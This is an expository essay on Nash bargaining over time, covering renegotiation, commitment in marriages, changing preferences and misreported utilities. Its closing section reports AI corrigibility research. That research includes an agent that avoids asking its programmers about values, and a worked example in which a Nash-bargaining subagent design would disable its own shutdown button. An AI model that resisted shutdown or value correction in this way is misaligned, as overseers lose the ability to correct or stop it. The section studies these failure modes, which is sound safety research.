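The parties must also keep discounting from the original date. Marín-Solano (2022), in *Dynamic Bargaining and Time-Consistency in Linear-State and Homogeneous Linear-Quadratic Cooperative Differential Games*, notes that when parties discount the future at different rates, the plan that is best for the group at one time isn't best later. Suppose Ana values each year's grain at 0.8 times the previous year's, and Ben at 0.9 times. If they start with equal weights, a unit of grain for Ana ten years later counts 31 per cent as much as a unit for Ben. If they restart the calculation in that year with equal weights,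 the two units count equally and the plan changes, even though Ana and Ben each care about the same things as before.

### Bargaining again at every stage

Many real parties can't bind themselves to the original plan, and some of the literature therefore builds renegotiation into the solution. Sorger (2006), in *Recursive Nash bargaining over a productive asset*, proposed a solution of this kind for parties who use an asset together. Yeung and Petrosyan, in *On Subgame Consistent Solution for NTU Cooperative Stochastic Dynamic Games*, let the weights change at each stage so that the parties apply the same principle throughout. If the principle is the Nash solution, the weights at stage k are those that maximise

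∏_i [W_i(k, x) − V_i(k, x)].

Here x is the state the parties have reached, W_i is party i's expected payoff from then on under the agreement, and V_i is its expected payoff from then on without cooperation. The calculation starts with the last stage and works backwards, so at each stage the parties take the results of their later bargains as given.

Ana and Ben settle the second of the two decisions by a coin toss, which is worth 0.5 to Ana and 5 to Ben. They know this when they settle the first. If Ana wins the first decision, the product of their totals is 10.5 × 5 = 52.5. If Ben wins it, the product is 0.5 × 6 = 3. Ana therefore wins the first decision outright.

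This assumes that if Ana and Ben fail to agree on the first decision, they never cooperate again. Marín-Solano compares this with the assumption that a disagreement lasts only a moment and the parties then resume talks. If Ana and Ben would still toss the coin for the second decision after failing to agree on the first, only the first decision is at stake in the first bargain, and they toss a coin for that too.

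| Arrangement | First decision | Second decision | Ana's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bargain, which both keep | Ana wins | Ben wins | 10 | 10 |
| New bargain each time, and any breakdown is permanent | Ana wins | Coin toss | 10.5 | 5 |
| New bargain each time, and any breakdown is brief | Coin toss | Coin toss | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The threat of permanent breakdown gives a better result than the one in the last row, but it may not be credible. Marín-Solano points out that parties who can negotiate again later have no reason to stay apart forever. Assuming brief breakdowns is more realistic in such cases, but it leads to the waste in the last row and no longer guarantees each party at least as much as it would get without any cooperation.

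Yeung and Petrosyan acknowledge that a solution is fully Pareto-efficient only if the principle leads to the same weights at every stage, which happens only in special cases. But there may be no constant weights that keep everyone better off than without cooperation, and they regard reaching a cooperative solution as more important than full efficiency. That is a good argument for changing the weights when the parties would otherwise have no agreement. If Ana and Ben can both rely on a single bargain, however, they have no reason to accept 5.5 each instead of 10.

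Transfers can remove much of the conflict. Suppose Ana and Ben farm together for two years and harvest 100 units each year. Leaving would give them 20 and 40 in the first year but 10 and 50 in the second, when Ana no longer has her tools. If they had never agreed, they would have had 40 and 80 over the two years, so the Nash solution gives them totals of 80 and 120. They expect to renegotiate in the second year and split that harvest 30 to 70. They can reach the Nash totals by splitting the first harvest 50 to 50. Ana then gets 10 units more in the first year than if her 80 were spread evenly, and this is the advance payment from the hold-up problem, which makes up for the 10 she loses in the second year.

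Rettieva describes the general method, which Leon Petrosyan and a colleague developed in the 1970s. At each date, a party's payments so far plus what it would get from a new bargain must equal its original total. The parties then have no reason to object to a new bargain, because it leaves their totals unchanged. The method requires something they can transfer, like grain, so it would not help Ana and Ben with the two decisions if neither had anything to transfer to the other.

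### Checking the agreement against exit

An agreement with fixed weights can still fail if a party would rather leave. *Stability and negotiation of long-term agreements in cooperative difference games* (Parilina, Reddy and Zaccour, 2020) gives divorce and Canada's departure from the Kyoto Protocol on climate change as examples of long-term agreements that ended early. The paper treats an agreement as a choice of weights for the whole period, so if the parties change the weights, the original agreement was by definition not consistent over time.

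For each date, Parilina and colleagues compare what each party would get by continuing the agreement with what it would get by switching to its best non-cooperative strategy. From this they can tell which agreements will last the whole period and when the others will break down. They can apply the test to the Nash solution or any other standard solution before anyone signs. If no acceptable agreement lasts to the end, they suggest that the parties adopt the longest feasible one and then negotiate another.

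Suppose Ana and Ben's agreement runs for three years, and by the third year Ben has learned enough about Ana's fields to make 65 units by leaving. Under a constant split of 40 to 60, he stays for two years and then leaves, so in the third year they have 75 units between them instead of 100. A constant split that gave Ben at least 65 units would last, but Ana would have to accept 35 or less from the beginning.

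The parties can keep the original split until one of them would leave, and then change it by just enough to keep that party. This is a middle option between a split that never changes and one recomputed every year. It treats what a party would get by leaving as a floor, like the outside options discussed earlier, and still measures gains from the state in which no agreement was made.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Ana's total |
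|---|---|---|---|---|
| What leaving would give Ana and Ben | 20, 40 | 10, 50 | 10, 65 | |
| Split never changes (full commitment) | 40, 60 | 40, 60 | 40, 60 | 120 |
| Split changes only to keep someone (limited commitment) | 40, 60 | 40, 60 | 35, 65 | 115 |
| Split recomputed each year (no commitment) | 40, 60 | 30, 70 | 22.5, 77.5 | 92.5 |

The names in brackets come from economists who study households. Full commitment needs enforcement in the third year, because Ben would have to accept 60 units when he could have 65. Under limited commitment, he has no reason to leave, and Ana loses only 5 units over the three years. She would lose 27.5 under annual bargaining, so limited commitment makes her much more willing to give up her tools. It still requires Ben to refrain from demanding more when Ana has become weaker.

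Whether he can get more by demanding it depends on what both expect to happen while they disagree. Miller and Watson, in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, study two parties who negotiate at the start of every period without outside enforcement. If they fail to agree, they make no payments and act in a predetermined way until the next negotiation. If they agree, they divide the gain over that disagreement outcome in fixed proportions. The disagreement outcome is a leave-now baseline, but what the parties do during a disagreement can depend on how they behaved before.

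In one of Miller and Watson's examples, both parties would do well by cooperating, but each is tempted to exploit the other. The best agreement for one party depends on both expecting that, if they disagree, that party will exploit the other for a period while the other keeps cooperating. The other accepts this because refusing would lead to a worse bargain next time. The same idea could protect Ana. She and Ben might both expect him to return her tools in any year without an agreement, and to get worse terms the following year if he keeps them. If he cares enough about later years, he returns the tools, and the leave-now baseline is again (20, 40).

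The method can't reproduce every baseline the parties might like, because the expected behaviour must be in each party's interest when the time comes. Miller and Watson also find that the division of bargaining power can greatly affect the total the parties achieve, whereas in the simple harvest example it affected only each party's share.

### Do spouses keep to their original weights?

Married couples provide some of the best evidence on what people do in this situation. Spouses make decisions together for many years, and one may give up a career much as Ana gives up her tools. Courts divide a couple's property after a divorce but rarely enforce a promise about who will spend what during the marriage. If spouses fully commit, the weights they start with should stay the same when their wages or prospects change. If they renegotiate, the spouse whose prospects improve should get more.

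Mazzocco (2007), in *Household Intertemporal Behaviour*, derived a formal test of whether spouses can commit to their original agreement. He built one model in which a couple's decisions always remain efficient from the point of view of that agreement, and another in which the spouses can't commit. Each model implies a set of equations relating a household's current consumption to its later consumption. The equations for full commitment are a special case of those without commitment, so he could use consumption data to test the restrictions that commitment adds. He applied the test to survey data on American households and rejected full commitment.

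This result rules out weights that never move, but it is compatible with spouses renegotiating constantly or only when one of them might leave. Lise and Yamada (2014), in *Household Sharing and Commitment*, studied how far the weights move, using Japanese panel data on each spouse's private consumption spending and time in paid work, housework and leisure. Most household surveys record only the couple's combined spending. With the individual figures, they could separate the effect of wages that the couple could predict when they married from the effect of unexpected changes.

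Differences in expected wages at the time of marriage strongly affected how couples divided consumption and time. Unexpected changes in relative wages also affected the weight on the wife, but about half as strongly, and the effect was statistically significant only for large changes. Lise and Yamada conclude that couples fully insure each other against small shocks and renegotiate after large ones.

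In the published version (2019), Lise and Yamada again found that the weights responded to large shocks but not to small ones. The adjustment was twice as large in the year before a divorce, and couples adjusted more often when both spouses had jobs. This is roughly what one would expect under limited commitment, because a small change in wages seldom makes leaving attractive but a large one may, and a spouse with a job can leave more easily than one without.

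Other explanations are possible. A small shock may have an effect too small to detect in the data. Couples close to divorce may be cooperating less for reasons unrelated to wages. If spouses hide income from each other, a change in what one spends need not reflect a change in their agreement. Nobody observes the weights directly, so Lise and Yamada infer them from spending and time use, using a model of what each spouse wants.

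Changes in divorce law give more direct evidence about leaving, because a new law can change a couple's alternatives without changing their wages. Many American states moved from requiring both spouses' consent to letting either one divorce unilaterally. Alessandra Voena's *Yours, Mine, and Ours* (2015) used panel data from states that changed their laws at different times. Where courts divided property equally, unilateral divorce was associated with higher household savings and lower employment among wives. Voena interprets this as a transfer to wives who had been receiving less than half of household resources. Such a wife could now leave with half of the property, so her husband had to offer her more to stay.

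Under a fixed baseline, a law passed after the wedding should not have improved these wives' terms, unless the couple had already allowed for that possibility. The evidence therefore suggests that the baseline doesn't stay entirely fixed when one party can leave. A fixed baseline can still apply to the many smaller changes that give nobody a reason to leave. Lise and Yamada's findings are closest to the limited-commitment row of the table, where Ben's improved prospects make no difference in the second year and leave Ana 5 units worse off in the third.

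Ana and Ben may have less room for such changes than a married couple. Affection, children and a shared home give spouses more to lose by leaving, so they may stay together through shocks that would end a business partnership. Two farmers would part much sooner if their pooled land yielded only slightly more than their separate farms. They can make the agreement withstand larger changes by placing a deposit with the miller, which anyone who leaves forfeits. If Ben would forfeit more than 5 units by leaving in the third year, he prefers staying with 60 units to leaving with 65 minus the forfeit, and the original split lasts to the end.

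## When a party's utility function changes

Ana changed what she could get without Ben when she handed over her tools, but she still wanted grain. What a party wants can also change. The value of the never-agreed state to that party can then change even though the state itself does not, and anyone applying the Nash rule has to decide which of the party's utility functions to use.

### An outcome or a number

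Suppose Ana's wishes stay the same, but she starts counting her utility at 2 per unit of grain instead of 1. If the contract gives her disagreement utility as the number 20 and nobody revises it, the product of gains becomes (2a − 20)(60 − a), where a is Ana's share of the harvest. This is largest when she gets 35 units, 5 fewer than before she changed the scale. If the contract instead specifies the disagreement outcome, in which Ana farms alone and harvests 20 units, her utility for that outcome becomes 40. The product is then (2a − 40)(60 − a), and she gets 40 units as before.

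Moving the zero of a party's utility function can do more damage. If Ana adds 100 to her utility for every agreement but her disagreement utility stays at 20, the Nash product becomes (a + 80)(60 − a). This falls as her share a rises, so the rule gives her no grain.

The parties should therefore fix an outcome and a utility function for valuing it. They have to value the agreement with the same function, because a gain is the difference between two utilities on the same scale. If Ana loses interest in grain and starts measuring her utility in hectares of woodland, subtracting her old 20 from her new utility produces a meaningless number. The parties can value both outcomes by her old function or both by her new one, but they can't mix the two.

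Parties often change their minds while their utility functions stay the same. If Ana votes against a park because she has learned that the site floods, only her beliefs have changed. A policy that depends on observations can already allow for this.

### Parks and roads

To see the effect of a real change of wishes, suppose Ana and Ben share a village budget and spend a fraction x on parks and the rest on roads. Ana likes parks and has utility √x, while Ben likes roads and has utility √(1 − x). If they don't agree, they build nothing, which is worth 0 to both. The product of their gains is √x × √(1 − x), which is largest at x = 1/2, so under the Nash solution they spend half the budget on parks.

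Before they have spent anything, Ana comes to prefer roads, and her utility function is now the same as Ben's. There are at least four ways to apply the rule:

| Whose functions enter the product | Parks' share | Utility to earlier Ana | Utility to later Ana | Utility to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's and Ben's original functions | 1/2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Ana's and Ben's current functions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
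| Earlier Ana, later Ana and Ben, as three equal bargainers | 1/3 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| The same three, with Ana's weight divided between her two selves | 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

With these utility functions, the share of the budget that goes to parks equals the share of bargaining power held by those who like parks. Earlier Ana has half the power if the original utility functions still apply, a third if she counts as one of three equal parties, and a quarter if she and her later self split Ana's half equally.

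Keeping the original functions gives Ana a reason to sign. If she knew that her utility function would change and that the rule would use current functions, the agreement would be worth no more to her than having none. But once she has changed, both she and Ben would rather spend everything on roads. After the wet spring, only the lucky party wanted to leave the agreement, whereas here neither party still wants the parks. If Ana and Ben have left deposits with the miller, he would have to enforce the contract against both their wishes.

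Using current functions serves the people who will live with the result, but it also exposes each party to changes in the other's preferences. Suppose Ben also likes parks, so the original agreement spends the whole budget on them. If Ana then comes to prefer roads, using current functions splits the budget equally, and Ben loses half his parks. He would keep all of them under the original functions.

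Counting Ana's earlier and later selves as two of three equal bargainers gives her more power for having changed her mind. Suppose that instead of turning to roads, she moves from liking flower beds to liking playgrounds, and that either kind of park would satisfy both selves. Two of the three bargainers now want parks, so the share for parks rises from 1/2 to 2/3. This is the same problem as with duplicate parties, and it has the same remedy, which is to make Ana's two selves share one party's power.

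Dividing Ana's weight therefore has the advantage that her past and present selves together have only one party's bargaining power against Ben, however often she changes. But the Nash axioms don't require an equal division, so someone has to decide how much a past self should count. If earlier Ana has a fraction w of Ana's weight, parks get w/2 of the budget, which can be anything from 0 to 1/2.

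### Do past desires count?

Derek Parfit, a philosopher who wrote about personal identity, described wanting above all to be a poet when he was young. He later lost the desire, and asked whether it still gave him a reason to write poems. He added that, when he was young, he had wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting to be one.

If Ana wanted parks only as a place for her own walks, her original utility function already ranks roads above parks if she stops walking. Keeping the original functions then gives the same result as using the current ones, and the budget goes to roads. The 1/2 in the table is based on the assumption that she wanted the parks whatever she might later feel, perhaps for the sake of the birds. Ana and Ben can avoid much of the difficulty by asking, when they sign, which kind of desire each of them has.

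Parfit's example comes up in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018), a book about how to decide when our values change over time. Pettigrew argues against the claim that past values should never count. Richard Brandt defended this claim, saying that we would find it strange if someone based a decision partly on what they had wanted ten years before.

Bill is an apparent counterexample to the view that only a person's present and future values count. He is a lifelong atheist who takes pride in facing death without religion, but on his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. The view implies that he should call one, which many people find hard to accept. Brandt suggested ignoring the new desire because it isn't "ideal". Pettigrew points out that if Brandt ignores Bill's new values for this reason and his old values because they are past, Bill has no values left to decide by.

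Pettigrew doesn't think Bill's case refutes Brandt either, because he thinks Bill still values integrity over comfort and fear is keeping him from acting on his values as he usually would. Pettigrew contrasts him with Brenda, an atheist who is moved to faith by Michelangelo's Pietà while she believes she has many years to live. She then has a car accident and asks for a priest as she is dying. Brenda's values have changed, and it seems at least permissible for her to act on the new ones. The same distinction applies to Ana and Ben. A demand that Ana makes in a panic about the harvest isn't evidence of a new utility function, and a rule that used current functions would have to avoid treating it as one.

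Pettigrew's own argument for giving past values weight starts from a case with two people. Roshni's grandmother worked long hours and gave up her own interests so that Roshni could have a good education, and she hoped Roshni would go to university. After her grandmother's death, Roshni leans slightly against going, but she gives her grandmother's wish enough weight that she decides to go. Few people would say she had made a mistake. Pettigrew then compares her with Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician and made sacrifices for it, including studying hard at school so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and decided to study physics. Her place at university depends on work that her earlier selves did for the sake of music, so she too may reasonably give their wishes some weight.

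Roshni's grandmother kept her values until she died, while Blandine abandoned hers. Pettigrew thinks this difference doesn't matter, because he treats a person as a group of selves, each of which keeps its values for as long as it exists. Anyone who thinks of Blandine as one person who changed her mind will find the comparison less convincing.

He also defends a stronger principle, that a self who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by past selves must give those selves' preferences some weight. Suppose the village builds its roads first, and Ana agrees only because the parks will follow. Her preferences then change, and she and Ben both want to spend the remaining money on more roads. The principle applies to later Ana, because she enjoys roads that earlier Ana accepted only for the sake of the parks. An interpersonal version applies to Ben, who benefits from the same sacrifice.

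Robert Nozick objected to principles of this kind by arguing that you can't throw a book into someone's house and then demand payment for it. This objection is weak in Ben's case, since he agreed to the exchange. It is stronger in later Ana's case because, on Pettigrew's way of counting selves, she didn't exist when her predecessor made the bargain.

Parfit's work supports both sides. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) argues that the moral importance of being the same person depends on how strongly our earlier and later selves are connected psychologically, so a weak connection makes past commitments less binding. This suggests that a greatly changed Ana owes Ben less under the old agreement. But as Pettigrew reports, Parfit also thought that someone can release you from a promise only if they are strongly connected to the self who received it. On that view, later Ana may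 not be able to excuse Ben from building the parks he promised to earlier Ana.

### Averages and products

Pettigrew's own rule takes a weighted average of a person's past, present and future utility functions. In slightly simplified notation, the value of an act is

V = Σ_s P(s) Σ_i α_{s,i} u_{s,i}

where s runs over the possible states of the world, P(s) is the present self's probability for each, u_{s,i} is the utility that the self at time i assigns to the act's result in state s, and α_{s,i} is that self's weight. Only the utilities are averaged across selves. The probabilities are those of the present self.

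Pettigrew finds few rational constraints on the weights. He rejects a requirement to weight all selves equally, because it would alienate some people from their own decisions. Instead he suggests giving more weight to selves closely connected to the present self, because they made sacrifices that benefit it, share its memories and beliefs, or share its values. On this approach, earlier Ana's weight would usually fall over time.

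We could use this average as Ana's single utility function in her bargain with Ben. With equal weights, the rule would maximise

(½√x + ½√(1 − x)) × √(1 − x),

and about 15 per cent of the budget would go to parks. This is less than the 25 per cent in the last row of the table, although in both cases Ana's two selves count equally. The difference arises because the table's rule multiplies the selves' utilities together. A product falls to zero if earlier Ana gets nothing, while an average can make up for her losses with later Ana's gains.

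An average also requires a way to compare the two selves' units of utility. If we count earlier Ana's utility as 2√x instead of √x, which represents the same preferences, the parks' share rises to about 28 per cent under the average but stays at 25 per cent under the product. Pettigrew considers several ways of putting different selves on a common scale, such as giving each a utility of 0 for its worst outcome and 1 for its best.

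Baqaee (2010) makes a separate argument for multiplying in *Intertemporal Choice*. He uses methods from bargaining theory to show that four simple axioms lead to a weighted geometric average of the utilities in each period, for finite and infinite time. A geometric average multiplies the utilities, with each raised to the power of its weight, whereas economists usually add weighted utilities. Suppose Ana has 100 units of grain to divide between two years, and her utility each year equals the grain she gets. With equal weights, the usual average is 50 for every division, so it doesn't favour any of them. The geometric average is 50 if she divides the grain equally, 30 if she takes 90 units in one year and 10 in the other, and zero if she eats nothing in one year.

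Baqaee's result concerns choice over time in general, and applying it to selves with different tastes requires a further step. If we take that step, Ana's combined utility is the square root of √x × √(1 − x), and bargaining with Ben leads to the table's last row. But a geometric average needs a meaningful zero for every self. In the village, the natural zero is that nothing gets built. For Parfit's young poet, the zero is harder to identify. A self who gets almost nothing under any plan will also have a very strong influence on the choice, though it has little to gain.

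Some economists treat a party's selves as separate parties instead of combining them. In *Time Preferences and Bargaining* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2017), a party whose impatience shifts predictably can't commit its later selves, so each of them plays separately. That may be a good way to predict what people will do, but it doesn't determine how much an arbiter should give each self.

### Foreseen, unforeseen, chosen and induced changes

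If Ana expects her tastes to change, the parties can schedule the work around the change. Suppose they will spend half the budget this year and half next year, and Ana prefers parks now but expects to prefer roads by next year. They should build the parks this year and the roads next year. Ben has to wait for his roads, but both parties will want them by then. If they build the roads first, neither will want the parks when they are due.

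Scheduling doesn't help when a party's utility function changes before the spending happens. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando can sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities, knowing that by the time he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. He should sign if only his present values count, but if his retired self counts equally, the decision depends on how much each outcome matters to each self. An agreement that uses the parties' original utility functions is like Fernando's pledge, which has to be enforced because his later self will want to withdraw.

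A change that nobody foresaw is similar to the unexpected frost. An open-minded pair, in the sense of Macé, Clifton and Kollin, would ask what they would have agreed if they had foreseen it. They might well have allowed revision by mutual consent if each cared mainly about whether their later self would be satisfied, but they would have refused if either cared about parks or roads for their own sake. Once Ana has changed, her account of what her earlier self would have said is unreliable, because both parties now gain if earlier Ana is thought to have been open to revision. Any record from the time of signing is better evidence.

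People sometimes choose to do things that will change their values. Pettigrew's Aneri is deciding between becoming a conservation officer, which suits her present values, and joining the police, which would probably make her value conformity more and would then suit her slightly better. Suppose Ana has a similar choice about a job that would turn her into a keen driver. Under current functions, earlier Ana would lose all her parks by taking the job, so she has a reason to turn it down that is unrelated to the job itself. Under original functions, she can take it without affecting the village plan. This is an advantage of keeping the original functions for people who want their values to develop.

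Induced changes are the hardest to deal with, because the other party may have caused them. If the rule uses current utility functions, Ben can raise his utility from 0.71 to 1 by turning Ana into a driver. He would give up as much as half the budget for this, since spending the remaining half on roads would still give him 0.71. He would give up to a third of the budget if the rule divided Ana's weight between her original and current selves, up to a quarter if it treated Ben and Ana's two selves as three equal bargainers, and nothing if it used original utility functions.

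Asking Ana afterwards whether she minds won't help, because she will say she is glad. Pettigrew shows how misleading this can be with the example of Deborah, who has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at about forty. The danger will have passed in three months. If she conceives now, she will probably come to love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait, but this is a poor reason not to wait. In a later paper on nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them, Pettigrew discusses a similar worry raised by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein, that a person may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

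Ana and Ben could agree to use their current utility functions unless one of them caused the other's to change. But Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that changes in values may come from outside, from within, or without any specific cause. If Ana has been riding in Ben's cart for ten years, it may be impossible to tell why her values changed. If they use their original utility functions, they don't need to know.

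### Why it pays to be less averse to risk

Ana can also improve her bargain without changing which outcomes she prefers. Suppose she and Ben are dividing 100 units of grain and get nothing without an agreement. If both have square-root utility, they get 50 units each. If Ana's utility instead equals the amount of grain she gets, a, while Ben still has square-root utility, the Nash solution maximizes a × √(100 − a), and she gets 66.7 units.

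Moving one unit from Ben to Ana, starting from an equal split, raises her utility by about 2 per cent and lowers his by about 1 per cent, so the product of their utilities goes up. Further transfers raise the product until the two percentages are equal. A more risk-averse person has a utility function that flattens out sooner, so they lose a smaller fraction of their utility when they give up a unit.

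Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved the general result in 1981. According to *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002), they showed that a party does better if its opponent is replaced by someone who has the same preferences over riskless outcomes but is more averse to risk. This holds for both the Nash solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and later work extended it to any number of parties.

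An arbiter would find this result harder to justify than would someone predicting the outcome of a negotiation. In the breakdown game, a cautious bargainer settles for less because refusing an offer might end the talks. When Ana and Ben deliberately apply a rule, there are no talks to break down, and the final split involves no gamble. Ben still gets 16.7 units less because of how he feels about gambles he will never face, which is a drawback of using lotteries to measure utility.

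However, the advantage is less general than it looks. Rausser and Simon (*Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, 2016) show that a party's share under the Nash solution depends specifically on its aversion to gambles that include bad outcomes. If Ben's utility equals his grain and Ana has square-root utility, she gets 33.3 units. If her utility changes so that it rises in proportion to her grain up to 25 units and logarithmically above that, she becomes more averse to every gamble whose prizes are all above 25 units, but less averse to gambles that might leave her with very little. Her share then rises to about 40 units.

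Rausser and Simon prove that this can happen for any cut-off above zero. One bargainer can be more averse than another to all gambles except those that risk breakdown or something nearly as bad, and still do better against every opponent. We therefore cannot safely predict who will gain from the rule by asking who is generally more cautious.

Risk aversion can even be an advantage if the agreement is risky. In *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, Roth and Rothblum (1982) consider agreements that might leave a party worse off than disagreement would. A more risk-averse party needs better terms to accept such an agreement. Suppose Ana and Ben would each harvest 30 units alone. Their pooled land yields 100, but there is a 1 in 5 chance that a pest will spread across it and destroy the whole harvest. If both have utility equal to grain, they agree to split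 any harvest equally. If Ana has square-root utility instead, the Nash solution gives her 54.5 units when the harvest survives.

Many joint policies carry risks of this kind, so a party can't always tell whether it would gain by becoming bolder or more cautious. It would have to know the whole feasible set first.

### Reporting a false utility function

Pretending to have a different utility function is easier than acquiring one. An arbiter can see how much grain Ana gets, but can learn how she feels about gambles only from her choices and what she says.

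Yakar Kannai solved the simplest case in the 1970s, as did Crawford and Varian (1979) in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*. Suppose everyone knows that both parties want more grain, and each can claim any degree of risk aversion but can't claim to enjoy risk. Each party then does best to claim no risk aversion, whatever the other says, as Gómez (2003) explains in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*. When both do this, they split the grain equally. If Ana really has square-root utility and Ben's utility equals his grain, honest reports give her 33.3 units, while strategic ones give her 50.

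Even when the parties' lies cancel out and leave an equal division, they can destroy useful information. In the example with wet and dry springs, both parties had square-root utility and insured each other by sharing the harvest equally in all weathers, which was worth 7.07 to each. If both claim to be indifferent to risk, a policy that gives the whole harvest to the lucky party has the same product as equal sharing. The rule might then select either policy, although the gamble is really worth only 5 to each party.

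Gómez sees no reason why someone willing to lie about their utility function would stop at claiming indifference to risk. If parties can also claim to enjoy risk, there is no longer a single best lie. He assumes that a coin toss decides who gets everything when the reported feasible set isn't convex. With the same true utilities as before, any split that gives Ana between 25 and 50 units can then be an equilibrium. When Ana gets 25 units, she does only as well as she would with the coin toss, and when she gets 50, the same is true of Ben. A party that can commit to its report first can choose its preferred split within this range.

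Parties can also lie about what they want. In the earlier example, Ana's use of Ben's track was worth 10 units to her, and a single bargain over the track and the grain gave each of them a gain of 25. If Ana claims that the track is worth only 4, the reported surplus is 44 and the rule gives each a reported gain of 22. She gets 38 units of grain instead of 35, and her true gain is 28.

When there are several goods and no party knows what the others want, the results are better than one might fear. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) studies two parties who divide a collection of goods based on the utility functions they report. One set of equilibria leads to the divisions they could reach by starting with half of everything each and trading at market prices according to their true preferences. Kıbrıs extends this to parties who start with their own goods, and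 to public goods such as a road, where each party pays a personal price that reflects what the road is worth to it.

There may be other equilibria, though, and these can be inefficient. When only two parties trade private goods, every equilibrium in linear reports leads to such a division. With more parties, or with public goods, Kıbrıs's guarantee generally requires that people prefer having some of every good to going without any one of them. An arbiter could ask for linear reports to steer the parties towards these outcomes, but would then be relying on the parties' competing false reports instead of applying the Nash rule to their real preferences.

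Claiming to be bold isn't always the best strategy. Osborne analyses a simple bargaining game in which the parties don't know each other's attitudes to risk, and finds that someone may want to appear more risk-averse than they are. His game models haggling, so it doesn't undermine the results about reports to an arbiter. But his finding makes it harder to detect lies by watching how people behave in other negotiations.

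### Fixing the utility functions at signing

Ana and Ben could agree that only the utility functions they have on the day they sign will count. After that day, neither can improve the deal by becoming bolder or by persuading the other to like roads. However, each still has a reason, before signing, to acquire the utility function that will get the best terms.

Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 100 units of grain and would have nothing without an agreement. Both start with square-root utility, but each can learn to be indifferent to risk by giving up 5 units of grain. If neither does so, they get 50 each. If only Ana does, she gets 66.7 and keeps 61.7. If only Ben does, she gets 33.3. If both do, they get 50 each and keep 45. Ana ends up with more grain by changing herself whatever Ben does, and the same is true of Ben. So both change, and each ends up with 5 units less than if neither had.

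Demski's comment on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes a nastier version, in which a party changes its preferences so that the equilibrium baseline moves closer to the threat it wants to make. Ana would lose 5 units by burning Ben's crop, so this baseline did not include the fire and she got 40. If she learns to enjoy fires and gains 10 units of pleasure from this one, burning the crop becomes her best choice without an agreement. The disagreement point is then (25, 0), and her share rises to 62.5.

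If Ana comes to enjoy setting fires, Ben's bargaining position doesn't get worse, because the disagreement point is the state in which they never met and she couldn't have burned his crop. He can still lose out if she becomes more willing to take risks, because that changes how she values every outcome, including her share of the harvest.

Ana and Ben could choose an earlier date, before either expected to bargain. This removes the motive, but someone then has to reconstruct what they wanted at a time when nobody was keeping a record. A more practical safeguard is to sign early and quickly, so that neither has much time to prepare. They can also limit how much their utility functions affect the result, for example by assuming the same attitude to risk for both. This makes the Nash split less responsive to what each of them really wants, but it also gives them less reason to lie or to change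 their own preferences.

### An agent that can influence its own goal

A machine may be able to influence which goal it will pursue, much as Ben could influence Ana's tastes. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes an agent that can ask its programmers what to value. In his deliberately silly example, the agent values cakes and deaths equally, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which is worth 1.5 by its present values. If it asks, it is equally likely to learn that only cakes matter or that only deaths do, and it will act on the answer. By its present values, asking is worth ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 1.5 = 1, so it decides not to ask.

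The error here is to judge later acts by earlier values. Correcting it isn't enough if the agent can predict the programmers' answer. An agent that expects them to choose cake will still avoid asking, because one cake scores less than three deaths. If its options were three cakes or one death, it would be eager to ask. Armstrong proposes an agent that pursues its old goal before a change and its new goal afterwards, and gains nothing by preventing or causing the change.

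*Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn’t solve the Shutdown Problem* considers the Nash product as another possible remedy. It starts from John Wentworth and David Lorell's proposal for building a corrigible agent, meaning one that its users can shut down and that doesn't try to manipulate whether they do. The agent would consist of two subagents that have to reach agreement, one that wants to carry out a task and one that wants the agent to shut down when told to. Wentworth and Lorell didn't specify how the two would bargain, and the paper examines what happens if the subagents use the Nash solution.

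In its model, the agent acts once, sees whether anyone has pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. It has two goals, its task and shutdown, each with a utility between 0 and 1 and a disagreement utility of 0. After a press, the shutdown goal is worth 1 if the agent shuts down and 0 if it carries on. Without a press, the shutdown goal is worth a constant k. The agent maximises the expected product of the two utilities. Carrying on after a press makes the product 0, so the agent shuts down as long as the task's utility is still above 0 when it does.

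The problem arises with the agent's first action. Suppose the task is worth 0.8 if the agent keeps running and 0.2 if it shuts down, and k is 1. The product is then 0.8 if the button isn't pressed and 0.2 if it is. If the probability of a press is ½, the expected product is 0.5. If the agent can disable the button by giving up 0.1 of the task's value, the expected product rises to 0.7, so the agent disables it.

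Lowering k can reverse the problem. If k is 0.1, the product is 0.08 without a press and 0.2 with one, for an average of 0.14. The agent would give up 0.05 of the task's value to press its own button, because this leaves it with 0.15. At k = 0.25 the two cases are equal and the agent has no reason to interfere. But this equality depends on the task's value, and if the agent finds a way to raise the 0.8 to 0.9, it again prefers not to be shut down. One could keep adjusting the utilities to make the cases equal, which is close to Armstrong's idea of indifference, but according to the post, this approach has its own problems.

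For Ana and Ben, keeping the original utility functions removed any reason to influence Ana's tastes. That approach doesn't work here, because the button is meant to change what the agent does. The agent has to respond to the press without caring in advance whether it happens, and multiplying the two goals doesn't achieve this.

The author doesn't claim to refute Wentworth and Lorell, whose proposal treats the two expected utilities differently. The post's toy model has one button and equal bargaining powers, and the author only suspects that unequal powers would fail in a similar way. The argument shows that we can imagine an action that would tempt the agent, but a particular agent might not have one available. The author wonders whether the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would do better, because an agent following it need not act as if it were maximising a single utility function.

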